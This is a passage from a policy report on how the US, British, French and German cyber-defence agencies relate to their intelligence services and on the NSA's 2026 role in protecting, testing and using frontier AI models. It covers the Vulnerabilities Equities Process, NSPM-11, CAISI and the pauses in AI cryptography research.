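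Congress has since required the director of national intelligence to send it classified figures every year, with an unclassified appendix that gives the number of flaws disclosed and the number known to have been patched. The law, published on the government site GovInfo, also requires agencies to report changes to the process. By early 2025 only one year's appendix was public, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which is one page long.

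| Question about fiscal year 2023 | Public answer |
|---|---|
| How many flaws did the government disclose? | 39 |
| How many of those had it kept secret in earlier years? | 10 |
| How many disclosed flaws did companies patch? | Unknown; intelligence agencies do not collect this |
| How many flaws did the board review? | Not published |
| How many did it keep secret? | Not published |
| How many flaws skipped the review? | Not published |
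| How often did offensive agencies outvote defensive ones? | Not published |

Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws the board reviews. If the rate was exactly 90% in 2023, the board considered about 43 flaws and kept about four. But that percentage counts every flaw equally, so an agency could report nine minor flaws, keep one as powerful as EternalBlue, and still reach 90%. The ten reconsidered flaws show that a flaw can stay secret for years before it enters the disclosure figures. Zero Day cites RAND research on a different set of flaws, which generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported or accidentally removed them.

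A president can also change the balance without new legislation, because most of the process is policy. Jason Healey, a former CISA strategist, told Zero Day that the Trump administration could make secrecy the default instead of disclosure. In *After the Flood*, Daniel and Healey (2026) argue that AI will find so many new flaws that the government has to change how it decides which ones to keep. Agencies that each get five days to consider a flaw would struggle to examine thousands carefully.

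### What an outsider could reasonably infer

An outsider would learn very little from counting the cases on each side, because the known cases aren't a random sample of what the NSA does. The public learned about EternalBlue from thieves and about the January 2020 disclosure from the agency itself. The reasons behind the agency's choices are more useful. The NSA has tended to fix weaknesses it thought other countries could exploit, and to keep or create weaknesses it thought only it could use. It has sometimes badly misjudged which weaknesses others could exploit.

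For an American AI lab, this pattern is fairly encouraging. The NSA has a strong reason to stop China from stealing the lab's model, because the theft would hurt the United States regardless of the agency's other work. The lab can probably trust a warning about Chinese hackers or a report of a vulnerability in its servers, and can check much of that information itself. It should be more careful with equipment it cannot inspect or encryption designs that contain unexplained numbers. A foreign company, or an American one whose customers interest the NSA's spies, would have reason to be warier.

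A rival worries instead that guards who sincerely protect the lab may still pass on flaws in software the rival also uses. If NSA staff at a lab found 20 flaws in programs that Chinese data centers run, and the agency had an independent 90% chance of reporting each one to its maker, the chance that it would keep at least one secret would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With a 99% reporting rate, the chance would still be about 18%. A Chinese analyst could therefore accept what American officials have said about their disclosure rate and still expect the lab's guards to help American hackers eventually.

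That expectation would remain even if today's NSA behaved better. The agency merged its defenders with its spies in 2016, set up a new defensive directorate in 2019 and began replacing its directorates in 2026. The next director could undo any internal separation Rudd creates, and a rival might not find out for years.

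## CISA and the national cyber agencies of Britain, France and Germany

A government can put its cyber defenders in a different agency from its spies, so that keeping them apart doesn't depend on the next NSA director. Germany did this in 1991, when it took cipher specialists out of its foreign intelligence service and founded the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). France created a civilian cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, in 2009. The United States has CISA, though the NSA kept a defensive mission too. Britain considered the question in 2015 and decided to put its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) inside GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

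| Country and defensive body | Separate heads for spying and military attack? | Defenders in a different agency from the spies? | In a different department? | Limits on information and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CISA | No, Rudd leads both | Yes, but the NSA has defenders too | Yes, Homeland Security | Companies' threat data goes to the military automatically, for listed uses only; NSA staff may work at CISA |
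| Britain: NCSC | Yes, though GCHQ helps run the attack force | No | No | GCHQ may use what the NCSC learns for any of its functions |
| France: ANSSI | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the prime minister | A policy of separation, with regular technical exchanges |
| Germany: BSI | Yes | Yes | Yes, Interior Ministry | The BSI may help spies on broad conditions and must record their requests |

The United States is the only one of the four countries where one officer leads both the main signals intelligence agency and the military's offensive cyber force. Yet CISA is formally much further removed from the intelligence agencies than Britain's NCSC is. Ending this "dual-hat" arrangement would bring the United States into line with its allies only on separating the leadership of signals intelligence from that of military cyber attack.

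### What CISA's founding law allows

The *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* turned part of the Department of Homeland Security into CISA, an agency whose director reports to the department's secretary. The law directs CISA to help secure civilian government networks, help victims of cyber incidents limit the damage, and look for others with the same weakness. It gives CISA no power to break into foreign networks. CISA can order civilian agencies to fix flaws, and since 2021 it has been able to subpoena internet providers to find out who owns a vulnerable device. But it generally can't make a company accept its help.

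By law, CISA gives technical assistance "upon request" to owners and operators of critical infrastructure. AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, though a lab could probably qualify under information technology. CISA would therefore need an invitation to guard a lab, which suits the voluntary help on offer now but would not let it impose security on a reluctant company.

The same law ties CISA to the intelligence agencies. The secretary may receive and analyze intelligence from the rest of the government, and several agencies, including the NSA and the CIA, may lend staff to CISA for analytic work. The provision on these loans doesn't require a waiting period before staff return to their old jobs. If 20 CISA officials were working at a lab, some could lawfully be NSA employees on loan, and a rival could reasonably distrust the whole group as a result.

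### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA's main channel to AI companies is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it founded in 2021 to plan defenses with large technology firms. The collaborative's AI group focuses on working with leading AI companies, according to Horizon. In 2024 the group held two exercises in which officials and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, practiced responding to an attack on an AI system. In January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies can report such attacks and what CISA will do with the reports.

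This work is useful, but much of it concerns sharing information after an incident. Vetting a lab's staff or testing whether its data center could withstand a foreign intelligence service would take far more people with much rarer skills. The collaborative is also less separate from offensive missions than its place within CISA suggests, because its government partners have included the NSA and Cyber Command since the start. An AI company that joins may be dealing with the military's offensive cyber staff in the same forum as civilian defenders.

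CISA also depends on the NSA for much of what it knows about foreign hackers, because it can learn a great deal from victims and security companies but does not spy. The two agencies often publish warnings together. In May 2023, for example, they joined the FBI and allied agencies in describing how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, hid in American infrastructure by using tools already installed on its victims' computers. Joint warnings give companies one set of instructions instead of several. They also put CISA's name beside the NSA's on accusations against China, and Chinese accusations have named CISA in return.

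### CISA in 2026

CISA was in poor shape to take on more work in 2026. It had lost more than 1,000 people, a third of its workforce, since Trump returned to office, according to Matishak (2026) in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*. Reports of its budget cuts differ widely. Senator Elissa Slotkin put the cut at $385 million, as Gooding (2026) reported in *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*. Matishak wrote of "billions", which is hard to reconcile with an annual budget of about $3 billion.

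The agency had started to rebuild. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs. In September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). Hiring all 600 would replace about 60% of the people who left, but replacing their knowledge would take longer. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that those who left included David Stern, the driving force behind a program that warned organizations about ransomware. In August, Democrats in Congress asked the government's watchdog to study the effects of the cuts, saying that little was known about them.

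CISA had also gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed director. Nick Andersen, the third acting director, had run it since February 2026. An earlier nominee, Sean Plankey, had withdrawn after months of waiting, and in November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, a security executive from Palantir, whose software American spy agencies and the military use. At his hearing on November 19, LoSapio promised to find the gaps that the cuts had left. Matishak (2026), in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*, reported that he also declined to say who won the 2020 election and denied that the Capitol was attacked on January 6, 2021. The same day, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*, reported that a Democratic and a Republican senator planned to hold up the nomination.

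Trump's hostility to CISA began when the agency helped debunk his claims that the 2020 election was rigged. The whole agency suffered for it, though the dispute had little to do with how well CISA defends networks. Maintaining a defense-only body is what Quek calls an installment cost, and the United States has shown that it may stop maintaining one.

### Why Britain put its defenders inside GCHQ

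*Organising a Government for Cyber* (Hannigan 2019) is the best inside account of the NCSC. Robert Hannigan led GCHQ when the center opened, so he is not neutral, but he is frank about the arguments on each side.

Before the NCSC existed, about 15 British departments, agencies and police bodies thought they had a key role in cybersecurity, and few of their staff had deep technical skills. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, complained that companies were getting advice from too many places. Ministers considered putting the teams in one building and letting each keep its own boss, as Australia did at the time, but decided this would not go far enough.

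Most of the expertise was already in GCHQ. Its defensive branch made and approved codes, and the agency had secret data that a civilian body would have struggled to get. For some years the government had assumed that civilian teams could handle most incidents and call on GCHQ for the most sophisticated ones. In practice, GCHQ was detecting and defending against a growing number of advanced attacks. A lab that expects the most capable states to target its models has the same problem, because a civilian team is least able to handle the incidents that matter most to the lab.

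Another reason, Hannigan writes, was that complete ownership by GCHQ reassured foreign intelligence services about the security of the data they shared, and that they would have found a new civil service body hard to deal with. The NSA might be similarly reluctant to give its most sensitive warnings about Chinese hackers to a new agency for protecting labs. Some of the best warnings could then arrive late, or with too little detail for the lab to act on.

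Hannigan acknowledges that putting the defenders in a spy agency had drawbacks. Many GCHQ staff had regarded a posting to the defensive branch as a step backward. Britain tried to raise the standing of its defenders, whereas Obama's review group had wanted to move the NSA's out of the agency. The NCSC got a prominent chief executive with a seat on GCHQ's board, an office in central London where people without clearances could work, and staff on loan from companies. By 2019 it had about 740 people, and Hannigan expected that several hundred of them would always need to work at GCHQ's secret sites.

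Britain also gave the defenders a strong say in equities decisions. Under the process GCHQ published in 2018, the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that handles the hardest cases. In the American process, Homeland Security is one of many participants. A defender inside a spy agency can therefore have more influence over the decision on a particular flaw than one in a separate department. But a rival cannot see how the committee decides, and the chief executive still reports to the head of GCHQ.

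### France's stated policy of separation

France began planning its present system soon after the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, which disrupted government, bank and newspaper websites. Daviot (2020), writing for the French forum CyberCercle, traces it to a June 2008 defense white paper. The white paper announced both an offensive cyber capability under the defense ministry and a new agency under the prime minister to protect information systems. That agency, ANSSI, opened in 2009. The military's cyber command followed in 2017, and one of its first jobs was to write an offensive doctrine, according to the defense website War on the Rocks.

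French officials describe the separation as a principle. One told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the French model separates protection from intelligence, and defense from offense. The first separation keeps ANSSI apart from the DGSE, the foreign intelligence service, and the second from the military's offensive cyber forces. ANSSI's 2020 review, *Papiers numériques*, calls the agency's position in the prime minister's defense secretariat central to the model.

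The French usually defend this arrangement on domestic grounds. After a serious break-in, the people repairing a company's network may need to see almost everything on it, including emails and trade secrets, and a company will let them in more readily if they don't work for a spy agency. ANSSI's place under the prime minister also helps it give instructions to other ministries, which might be harder for a body inside one of them.

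A government can keep the agencies apart and still have them meet often. France's 2018 review of cyber defense set out a common doctrine for the first time, according to testimony at another Assemblée nationale hearing. The review also set up a center for coordinating responses to major attacks, where ANSSI's technical staff compare findings with the DGSE, the domestic intelligence service and the military's cyber command. By 2020, Daviot was already warning that France was drifting away from its original model.

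One French law further blurs the line between defense and offense, even though France is the country that most openly claims to keep them apart. Since 2013, when a serious cyberattack threatens the country, state services may enter the computers it came from to study it and stop its effects, on terms set by the prime minister. The law does not reserve this power for the offensive services. Such an operation would be defensive in purpose, but the owner of the computers would see an intrusion, which is the problem Buchanan described.

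### Germany's move out of the intelligence service

Germany's BSI grew out of a cipher office in the BND, the foreign intelligence service. For decades the office made codes for the government and worked on breaking those of other countries. In the late 1980s it took on computer security, and the government decided that this public work did not belong in an intelligence service. The BSI opened in January 1991 under the Interior Ministry, and the BND kept the job of breaking codes. Otto Leiberich, who had led the cipher office, became the BSI's first president.

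Moving the defenders into a separate agency did not end the BND's offensive work. The BND and the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than a hundred countries, and the BND kept its share until 1993. So for about two years the BSI, a new civilian agency, promoted good encryption while the BND, the service it came from, was helping to sell rigged machines abroad. A foreign customer of Crypto AG could have distrusted both agencies even if the BSI had done nothing wrong.

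Later disputes concerned the Interior Ministry, which can give the BSI instructions. The ministry also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, and in 2017 it set up an agency, ZITiS, to develop surveillance tools for them. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal documents indicating that the BSI had helped the police with spyware for tapping suspects' computers, despite publicly distancing itself from the project. A company that reported a flaw to the BSI could reasonably wonder whether the ministry would prefer to leave it unfixed.

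The government that took office in 2021 promised to make the BSI more independent and to have all state bodies report the security flaws they knew of. The following year, Interior Minister Nancy Faeser removed the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, within two weeks of a satirical television program accusing him of being too close to an association with Russian links. The ministry's inquiry led to no disciplinary case. The coalition collapsed in 2024 without giving the BSI the independence it had promised.

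### Where a reported flaw can legally go

Critics say the separation is only formal because the defenders tell the spies what they learn. What they share in practice is mostly secret, but the laws that govern sharing are public. Suppose an AI lab tells its country's defensive agency about a previously unknown flaw in its server management software, which Chinese data centers also use. Could the country's spies lawfully learn of the flaw?

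In the United States, the NSA and Cyber Command could learn what a company tells CISA, and in some cases CISA would have to tell their department, the Department of Defense. *Title 6—Domestic Security*, part of the federal code, sets the rules for threat information that companies share under a 2015 law. This information can include details of software flaws. When a company sends it through Homeland Security's real-time system, the system must automatically pass it to every "appropriate" federal entity. *Title 6* lists seven of them, including the Department of Defense and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

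CISA can't quietly hold information back from the military, because any control that delays or changes the data needs the unanimous agreement of the heads of all seven entities, including the defense secretary, and must affect all seven equally. Information that arrives by other routes must reach all seven as quickly as is practical. A one-way barrier covering the same information would conflict with these rules, although in theory it looked like the most promising signal.

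Congress did put some distance between companies and the NSA. The president may set up a second system for receiving the data, but not in the Department of Defense, and the law rules out the NSA by name. It also restricts what agencies may do with the data:

- They may use it to protect computer systems, or to identify a threat, its source or a security flaw.
- They may use it to deal with specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and with serious threats to children.
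- They may use it to prevent, investigate, disrupt or prosecute certain crimes, including espionage and the theft of trade secrets.
- They may not use it for anything else.

Using the lab's flaw to read a Chinese ministry's email would not seem to fit this list. But the list includes disrupting espionage, so it might allow using the flaw to break into a Chinese hacking group's servers and stop a theft from an American company. The law also calls for audits, and for penalties against officials who knowingly break the rules. So the United States has a kind of information barrier, but it limits how the military can use the information, not whether the military can see it. Auditors would find that limit hard to police, because an NSA hacker who has read about a flaw can't forget it, and might look for the same weakness and claim to have found it independently.

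The barrier also has gaps. It covers what companies share under the 2015 law, but it might not cover a flaw that CISA's own staff discovered while working on a lab's servers. The government would then decide what to do about the flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the NSA and Cyber Command both have a say.

In Britain, the NCSC is legally part of GCHQ, and the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets an intelligence service that obtains information for one of its functions use it for any of the others. A flaw that a lab reported to the NCSC could therefore lawfully reach GCHQ's hackers. The NCSC may have good reasons to prevent this, since companies would stop reporting flaws if they learned of it, but those reasons come from policy and self-interest rather than law.

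The French rules lie somewhere between these. Under a 2016 law, ANSSI does not have to refer people who report a flaw in good faith to prosecutors, and it must keep their identity confidential. A 2023 law requires software companies to tell ANSSI about significant flaws in their products. Neither provision expressly stops ANSSI from telling the DGSE about the flaw itself. The policy of separation may stop it in practice, but an outsider would have to take that on trust.

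Germany's law names the intelligence services. It has long allowed the BSI to support the BND in its legal duties when this is needed to prevent or investigate activities that either threaten information security or use information technology. The second category could cover almost any modern spying target. But the BSI must keep a record of each request for support, which an inspector could examine. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court also held that the state must weigh the danger of leaving an unknown flaw open against its value for surveillance.

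The critics are right that none of the four countries has built a barrier around what its defenders know, but how the agencies are organized still makes a difference. In three of the countries, a request has to go from one agency to another, so more people see it and have a chance to refuse. The German rule on keeping records is a modest example of what a checkable barrier would need, and it would probably be little burden to a state whose aim is protection.

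### What companies and allies seem to want

After Snowden's leaks, some politicians worried that companies would not work with a cyber center inside GCHQ. Hannigan reports that industry universally favored a body with deep expertise. That is a strong claim from the man who ran the agency, but by 2019 more than 4,000 companies and organizations were using the center's platform for sharing threat information. Hannigan says their main doubt was whether the government would give them useful information quickly enough in return. Global Government Forum's *Preventing cyber crime is central to GCHQ’s mission, says chief* (2017) reports that his successor, Jeremy Fleming, also defended the decision to put the center inside GCHQ.

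Hannigan worried more about companies distrusting a regulator than about them distrusting spies. The NCSC refused to become a regulator because companies share less with a body that can fine them. AI labs may likewise share less with an agency that both protects them and judges whether their models are safe to release. That would be a reason to separate the job of protecting labs from model testing as well as from offensive missions.

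American companies have shown most concern about lawsuits. The 2015 law shields them from liability when they share threat data properly. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend that protection to 2035. A temporary extension expires on December 11, 2026. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, would accept a long renewal only if it included a free speech provision. If the law lapsed, companies would lose liability protection for any data they shared afterward, and the law's limits on how the NSA may use that data would no longer apply.

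This evidence comes mostly from companies that see their own government's spies as allies. A British bank has little to fear from GCHQ, but an AI lab with customers around the world could lose some of them, since a foreign government might refuse to use its model if spies had worked inside the lab. The lab might accept somewhat weaker protection from a body like ANSSI to keep those customers.

Allied governments work with both defense-only cyber agencies and those tied to intelligence services. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published guidelines for building AI systems securely, and ANSSI, the BSI and the NSA all signed them. Being defense-only therefore doesn't stop an agency from cooperating with allies on public advice. Hannigan's point about allies concerned secret intelligence, which is harder to share and more valuable to a lab facing a capable state.

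### Whether rivals notice the difference

The accounts of why each country chose its arrangement are mostly about companies, ministries and allies, and contain very little about reassuring Russia or China. A few episodes are relevant to how rivals responded, but each has other explanations.

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange technical information about malware. The Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, which later became part of CISA, handled the exchange for the United States. Russia was evidently willing to deal with a civilian defensive body on a practical matter. But Russian officials could choose what to send, so the agreement doesn't show that they thought the team kept secrets from the NSA.

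Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, accepted much closer contact with defenders inside a spy agency. From 2010 it paid for a center in England where security-cleared staff examined its equipment and software, overseen by GCHQ and later the NCSC. Hannigan says the center could never give complete assurance about Huawei's products. Huawei let people answerable to GCHQ look for flaws in its code because it wanted to sell to British networks. A rival's decision to cooperate may therefore depend more on what it gains than on who asks.

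Kaspersky, an antivirus company based in Moscow, saw the BSI as acting for a hostile government, even though the BSI does only defensive work and is separate from the BND. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the BSI warned Germans against using Kaspersky's antivirus software. The company said the warning was political and challenged it in court, but German judges accepted the BSI's reasoning and Kaspersky lost.

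Any difference in how Russia and China treat ANSSI and the NCSC would be hard to attribute to how the two agencies are organized, because France and Britain differ in too many other ways. For example, Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance led by the United States, and France does not. If Chinese officials criticized the NCSC more often than ANSSI, they might be reacting to the alliance rather than to the NCSC's place inside GCHQ.

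A change within one country would be a better test, and Britain made one. From 2014 to 2016 its national team for responding to cyber incidents, CERT-UK, was a civilian body outside GCHQ. It then became part of the NCSC, inside GCHQ. Such teams routinely exchange reports about infected computers and fake websites with their foreign counterparts, including China's. If the Chinese team sent Britain fewer reports after the move, or took longer to answer British ones, while its dealings with France and Germany stayed the same, that would be some evidence that rivals care whether a country's cyber defenders belong to an intelligence agency. The NCSC and its foreign counterparts would have the records.

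## American government help to AI labs in 2026

In the first week of June 2026, President Trump signed two documents that settled which agencies would work with the frontier labs on security. Executive Order 14409 covers testing models and repairing software, and the memorandum NSPM-11 covers protecting the labs and using their technology. Both give the lead role to the NSA and other defense and intelligence agencies, and neither makes CISA responsible for protecting a lab.

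### Who the June documents put in charge

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, creates a category called "covered frontier models" for AI that is unusually good at hacking. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design a classified way of measuring this ability. The NSA's director sets the threshold but must consult several officials, including CISA's director.

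Developers may voluntarily let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorize a licensing requirement. The agencies had to work out the conditions of access, including those on confidentiality and "use". A strict condition on use could serve as an information barrier. For example, it might let NSA staff measure how well a model breaks into a practice network but forbid them to try it on a real Chinese network. The order doesn't require such a condition.

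CISA's own tasks mostly involve civilian networks, such as helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. CISA and the NSA also take part in a clearinghouse under the Treasury that coordinates finding software flaws and distributing patches. A lab whose model had found a thousand flaws in common software could send them there. NSA officials might then see the flaws before patches existed. The order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process or bar the NSA from using what it sees.

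NSPM-11 covers lab protection in one paragraph. It assigns the work to the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the NSA, acting through the AI Security Center. They had 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The memorandum does not mention CISA, but it gives the secretary of homeland security other tasks, such as helping to write basic AI security practices for the national security agencies.

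The White House text lists six kinds of help. They differ a good deal in what the helpers would learn, and therefore in how much a rival has to fear from them. The second and third columns below are judgments about what each kind would involve in practice.

| Help named in NSPM-11 | What the helpers would learn | Value for hacking a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Little, unless the lab reports back | Low |
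| Joint test attacks | Flaws in the lab's servers and software | High if the rival runs the same software |
| Help with vetting staff | Employees' debts, contacts and families | Low, though relatives abroad could interest spy recruiters |
| Joint security research | New defenses and the attacks they should stop | Moderate |
| Data center security | Weak points in power, cooling and remote management | High if the rival buys the same equipment |
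| Technical support like that for defense suppliers | Depends on the service, but could include flaws that scans turn up | Moderate |

Most of the danger comes from test attacks and data center work. A rule covering only what government defenders learn in those two jobs would address much of a rival's reasonable suspicion, and would still let the NSA warn labs about Chinese hackers.

### After the October deadline

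By early December the government had apparently not announced a protective partnership under NSPM-11 with any named lab. Some may exist in secret, since neither the NSA nor a lab would want to publicize how the lab defends itself. Secrecy has a drawback, though, because Chinese intelligence would then have to learn about the work from spies, leaks or job advertisements, and a leaked report that NSA staff are inside a lab is unlikely to include the limits on what they may do.

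The public arrangements concern safety rather than theft. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as self-regulation based on internal controls and independent audits.

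In early December, the AI companies set dates for their safety pledges. Each company agreed to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January, when each company also aims to hold a board review. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

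The accord is still linked to the intelligence agencies. The companies agreed the dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, a spy agency is helping to run what he calls "a secret regulatory regime" alongside a public framework that relies on auditors. A foreign government that found out would have some reason to doubt other official descriptions of the NSA's work at the labs.

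### Guarding the models and using them

The memorandum's paragraph on protecting AI labs appears among orders to use the labs' models. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as an attempt to do both at once. Within the same 120 days, defense and intelligence chiefs had to change their purchasing rules so that their staff would get the newest models quickly. They also had to start sharing AI models and data across the national security agencies.

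The director of national intelligence must also make foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection. The same official therefore helps keep foreign spies out of American AI companies and directs American spies toward foreign AI. This makes sense from Washington's point of view, since knowing what Chinese labs can do helps in judging what Chinese hackers might want. But Beijing would see one official both protecting American labs and directing theft from Chinese ones.

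Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the security help as part of a bargain. The government can't build frontier models itself, so it offers companies contracts and help with security, and threatens to end the contracts of those that limit how it uses their models. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, also discusses a demand that no company be able to disable or alter a model the military depends on without the government's approval. Under that demand, a lab that caught government cyber defenders passing its flaws to American hackers could still end the voluntary security partnership, but it would lose the option of retaliating by switching off the military's copy of its model.

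Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference after the June order, "We want access to all the models." Defense One points out that "access" could mean several things, from using a model through a company's own service to running a copy inside a government system. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. He promised that people would check the agency's use of AI against surveillance law, but those laws mainly protect Americans, so the promise offers little to a foreign government.

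Anthropic's Mythos is the clearest case of the government both protecting a lab and using its model. The NSA was reportedly testing Mythos for its ability to find weaknesses in the networks of China and three other states. The officials who described the trials did not say that the NSA had used Mythos in a live operation, but American hackers would need to know such weaknesses before they could break into a Chinese network.

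The NSA kept using Mythos while the rest of the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court. Anthropic had refused to drop two contract limits that barred using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon responded by calling the company a supply-chain risk, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of that decision. The NSA obtained exceptions, although parts of it lost access to Mythos 5 for a time during a separate dispute over export controls. Neither limit would have stopped the agency from looking for flaws in foreign government networks.

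This gives the NSA an offensive reason to protect Anthropic as well as a defensive one. If Chinese hackers stole the weights of Mythos, Chinese engineers could run the model on their own networks, see which flaws it found and fix them before American hackers could use them. Guarding the weights therefore also protects an American hacking tool. NSPM-11 makes it easier to compare the labs to military suppliers, because it offers them the kind of support that the government gives to those companies. A Chinese analyst could believe that every NSA employee at Anthropic was only preventing theft and still see them as guarding a weapon. Replacing them with CISA staff wouldn't change that, because the CISA staff would be guarding the same model.

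### The dispute over a civilian home

American critics of the NSA's role have mostly argued about who should test models. In May 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, seemed to have the job. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate the five companies' models before and after release and do related research. A month later, Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the most sensitive judgment, which is how well a model can hack. The order does not name CAISI, though the Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

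On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI objected politely by publishing a paper that asked for civilian agencies, particularly CAISI, to oversee the safety of frontier AI. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless praised the order for getting the balance right. The company wanted a familiar regulator and predictable rules. Chris Lehane, another OpenAI executive, argued that CAISI already had sophisticated tests and close relations with both OpenAI and Anthropic. He also worried that companies would not know when a model had crossed the NSA's threshold.

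After The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, defended the center in a letter of June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He was responding to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let it keep testing in partnership with the NSA and to let it publish where possible. He wanted the NSA to stay involved, calling its cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and citing the danger that foreign states would steal American models or corrupt their training data.

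Publishing evaluations helps foreign audiences as well as researchers. A Chinese engineer can read a published evaluation and judge whether the testers were measuring danger or looking for weapons, but can't tell from a classified score. CAISI is not neutral, however. Budd praised it for publicly reporting security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and hoped the reports would steer American businesses away from those models. Chinese officials could easily conclude that CAISI is competing with them too, even though it doesn't hack anyone.

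The case for the NSA is strongest when a test depends on secrets. To judge whether a model could break into a well-defended military network, testers need to know how the best human hackers do it, and much of that knowledge is classified. The NSA can compare a model's attacks with its own. CAISI could still handle the many tests that don't need this comparison, and Budd's proposal for joint work would allow that. The harder problem is that the NSA, unlike CAISI, has its own hackers and therefore an obvious use for a high-scoring model.

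In late 2026 several members of Congress proposed going further than Budd. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, described three proposals that would each create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three had become law by early December.

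Even if the civilian side wins all of these arguments, the NSA could still end up guarding the labs, because testing a model and protecting a lab are different kinds of work. A tester learns what the model could do to other people's networks by questioning it, perhaps for 30 days, over a connection the company controls, and never needs to know where the company keeps the weights. A guard needs to know where the weights are, who can reach them, which alarms an intruder would set off and which employees are in debt. The guard therefore learns the weaknesses of the lab's own network, and has to stay for as long as the lab has something worth stealing.

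The SAFE AI Act's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies would blur the line between regulator and protector. The evaluators would be civilians with a long-term presence in the building, and Congress might be tempted to have them watch for thieves too. Britain's NCSC avoided combining these roles for fear that companies would tell it less.

### Weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet

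The cryptography episode that became public in December 2026 is the best recent test of the NSA's dual role, because making and breaking codes are both among the agency's oldest jobs.

Much of the internet's encryption relies on calculations that are very hard to reverse. With RSA, one of the oldest methods, an ordinary computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant but would take far too long to recover them from the result. A large enough quantum computer could recover them, so NIST has approved "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics. Federal agencies originally had until 2035 to finish the slow changeover, but an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline to 2030.

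AI then began to find cryptographic weaknesses without a quantum computer. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with a version of Mythos. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

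Later findings stayed private. VandeHei reports that the administration and the labs had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told CAISI and the NSA about their fast progress. The labs had not cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and wanted any further work left to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a New York Times account summarized in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, added Google to the list. Its two unnamed sources said all three companies had paused. One of them dated Anthropic's pause to October, and Google's research nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure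 that every company had complied.

Most of this came out within a week:

- On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. It was not practical, but the company said it had become "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.
- On Wednesday, December 2, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology firms backed the advice.
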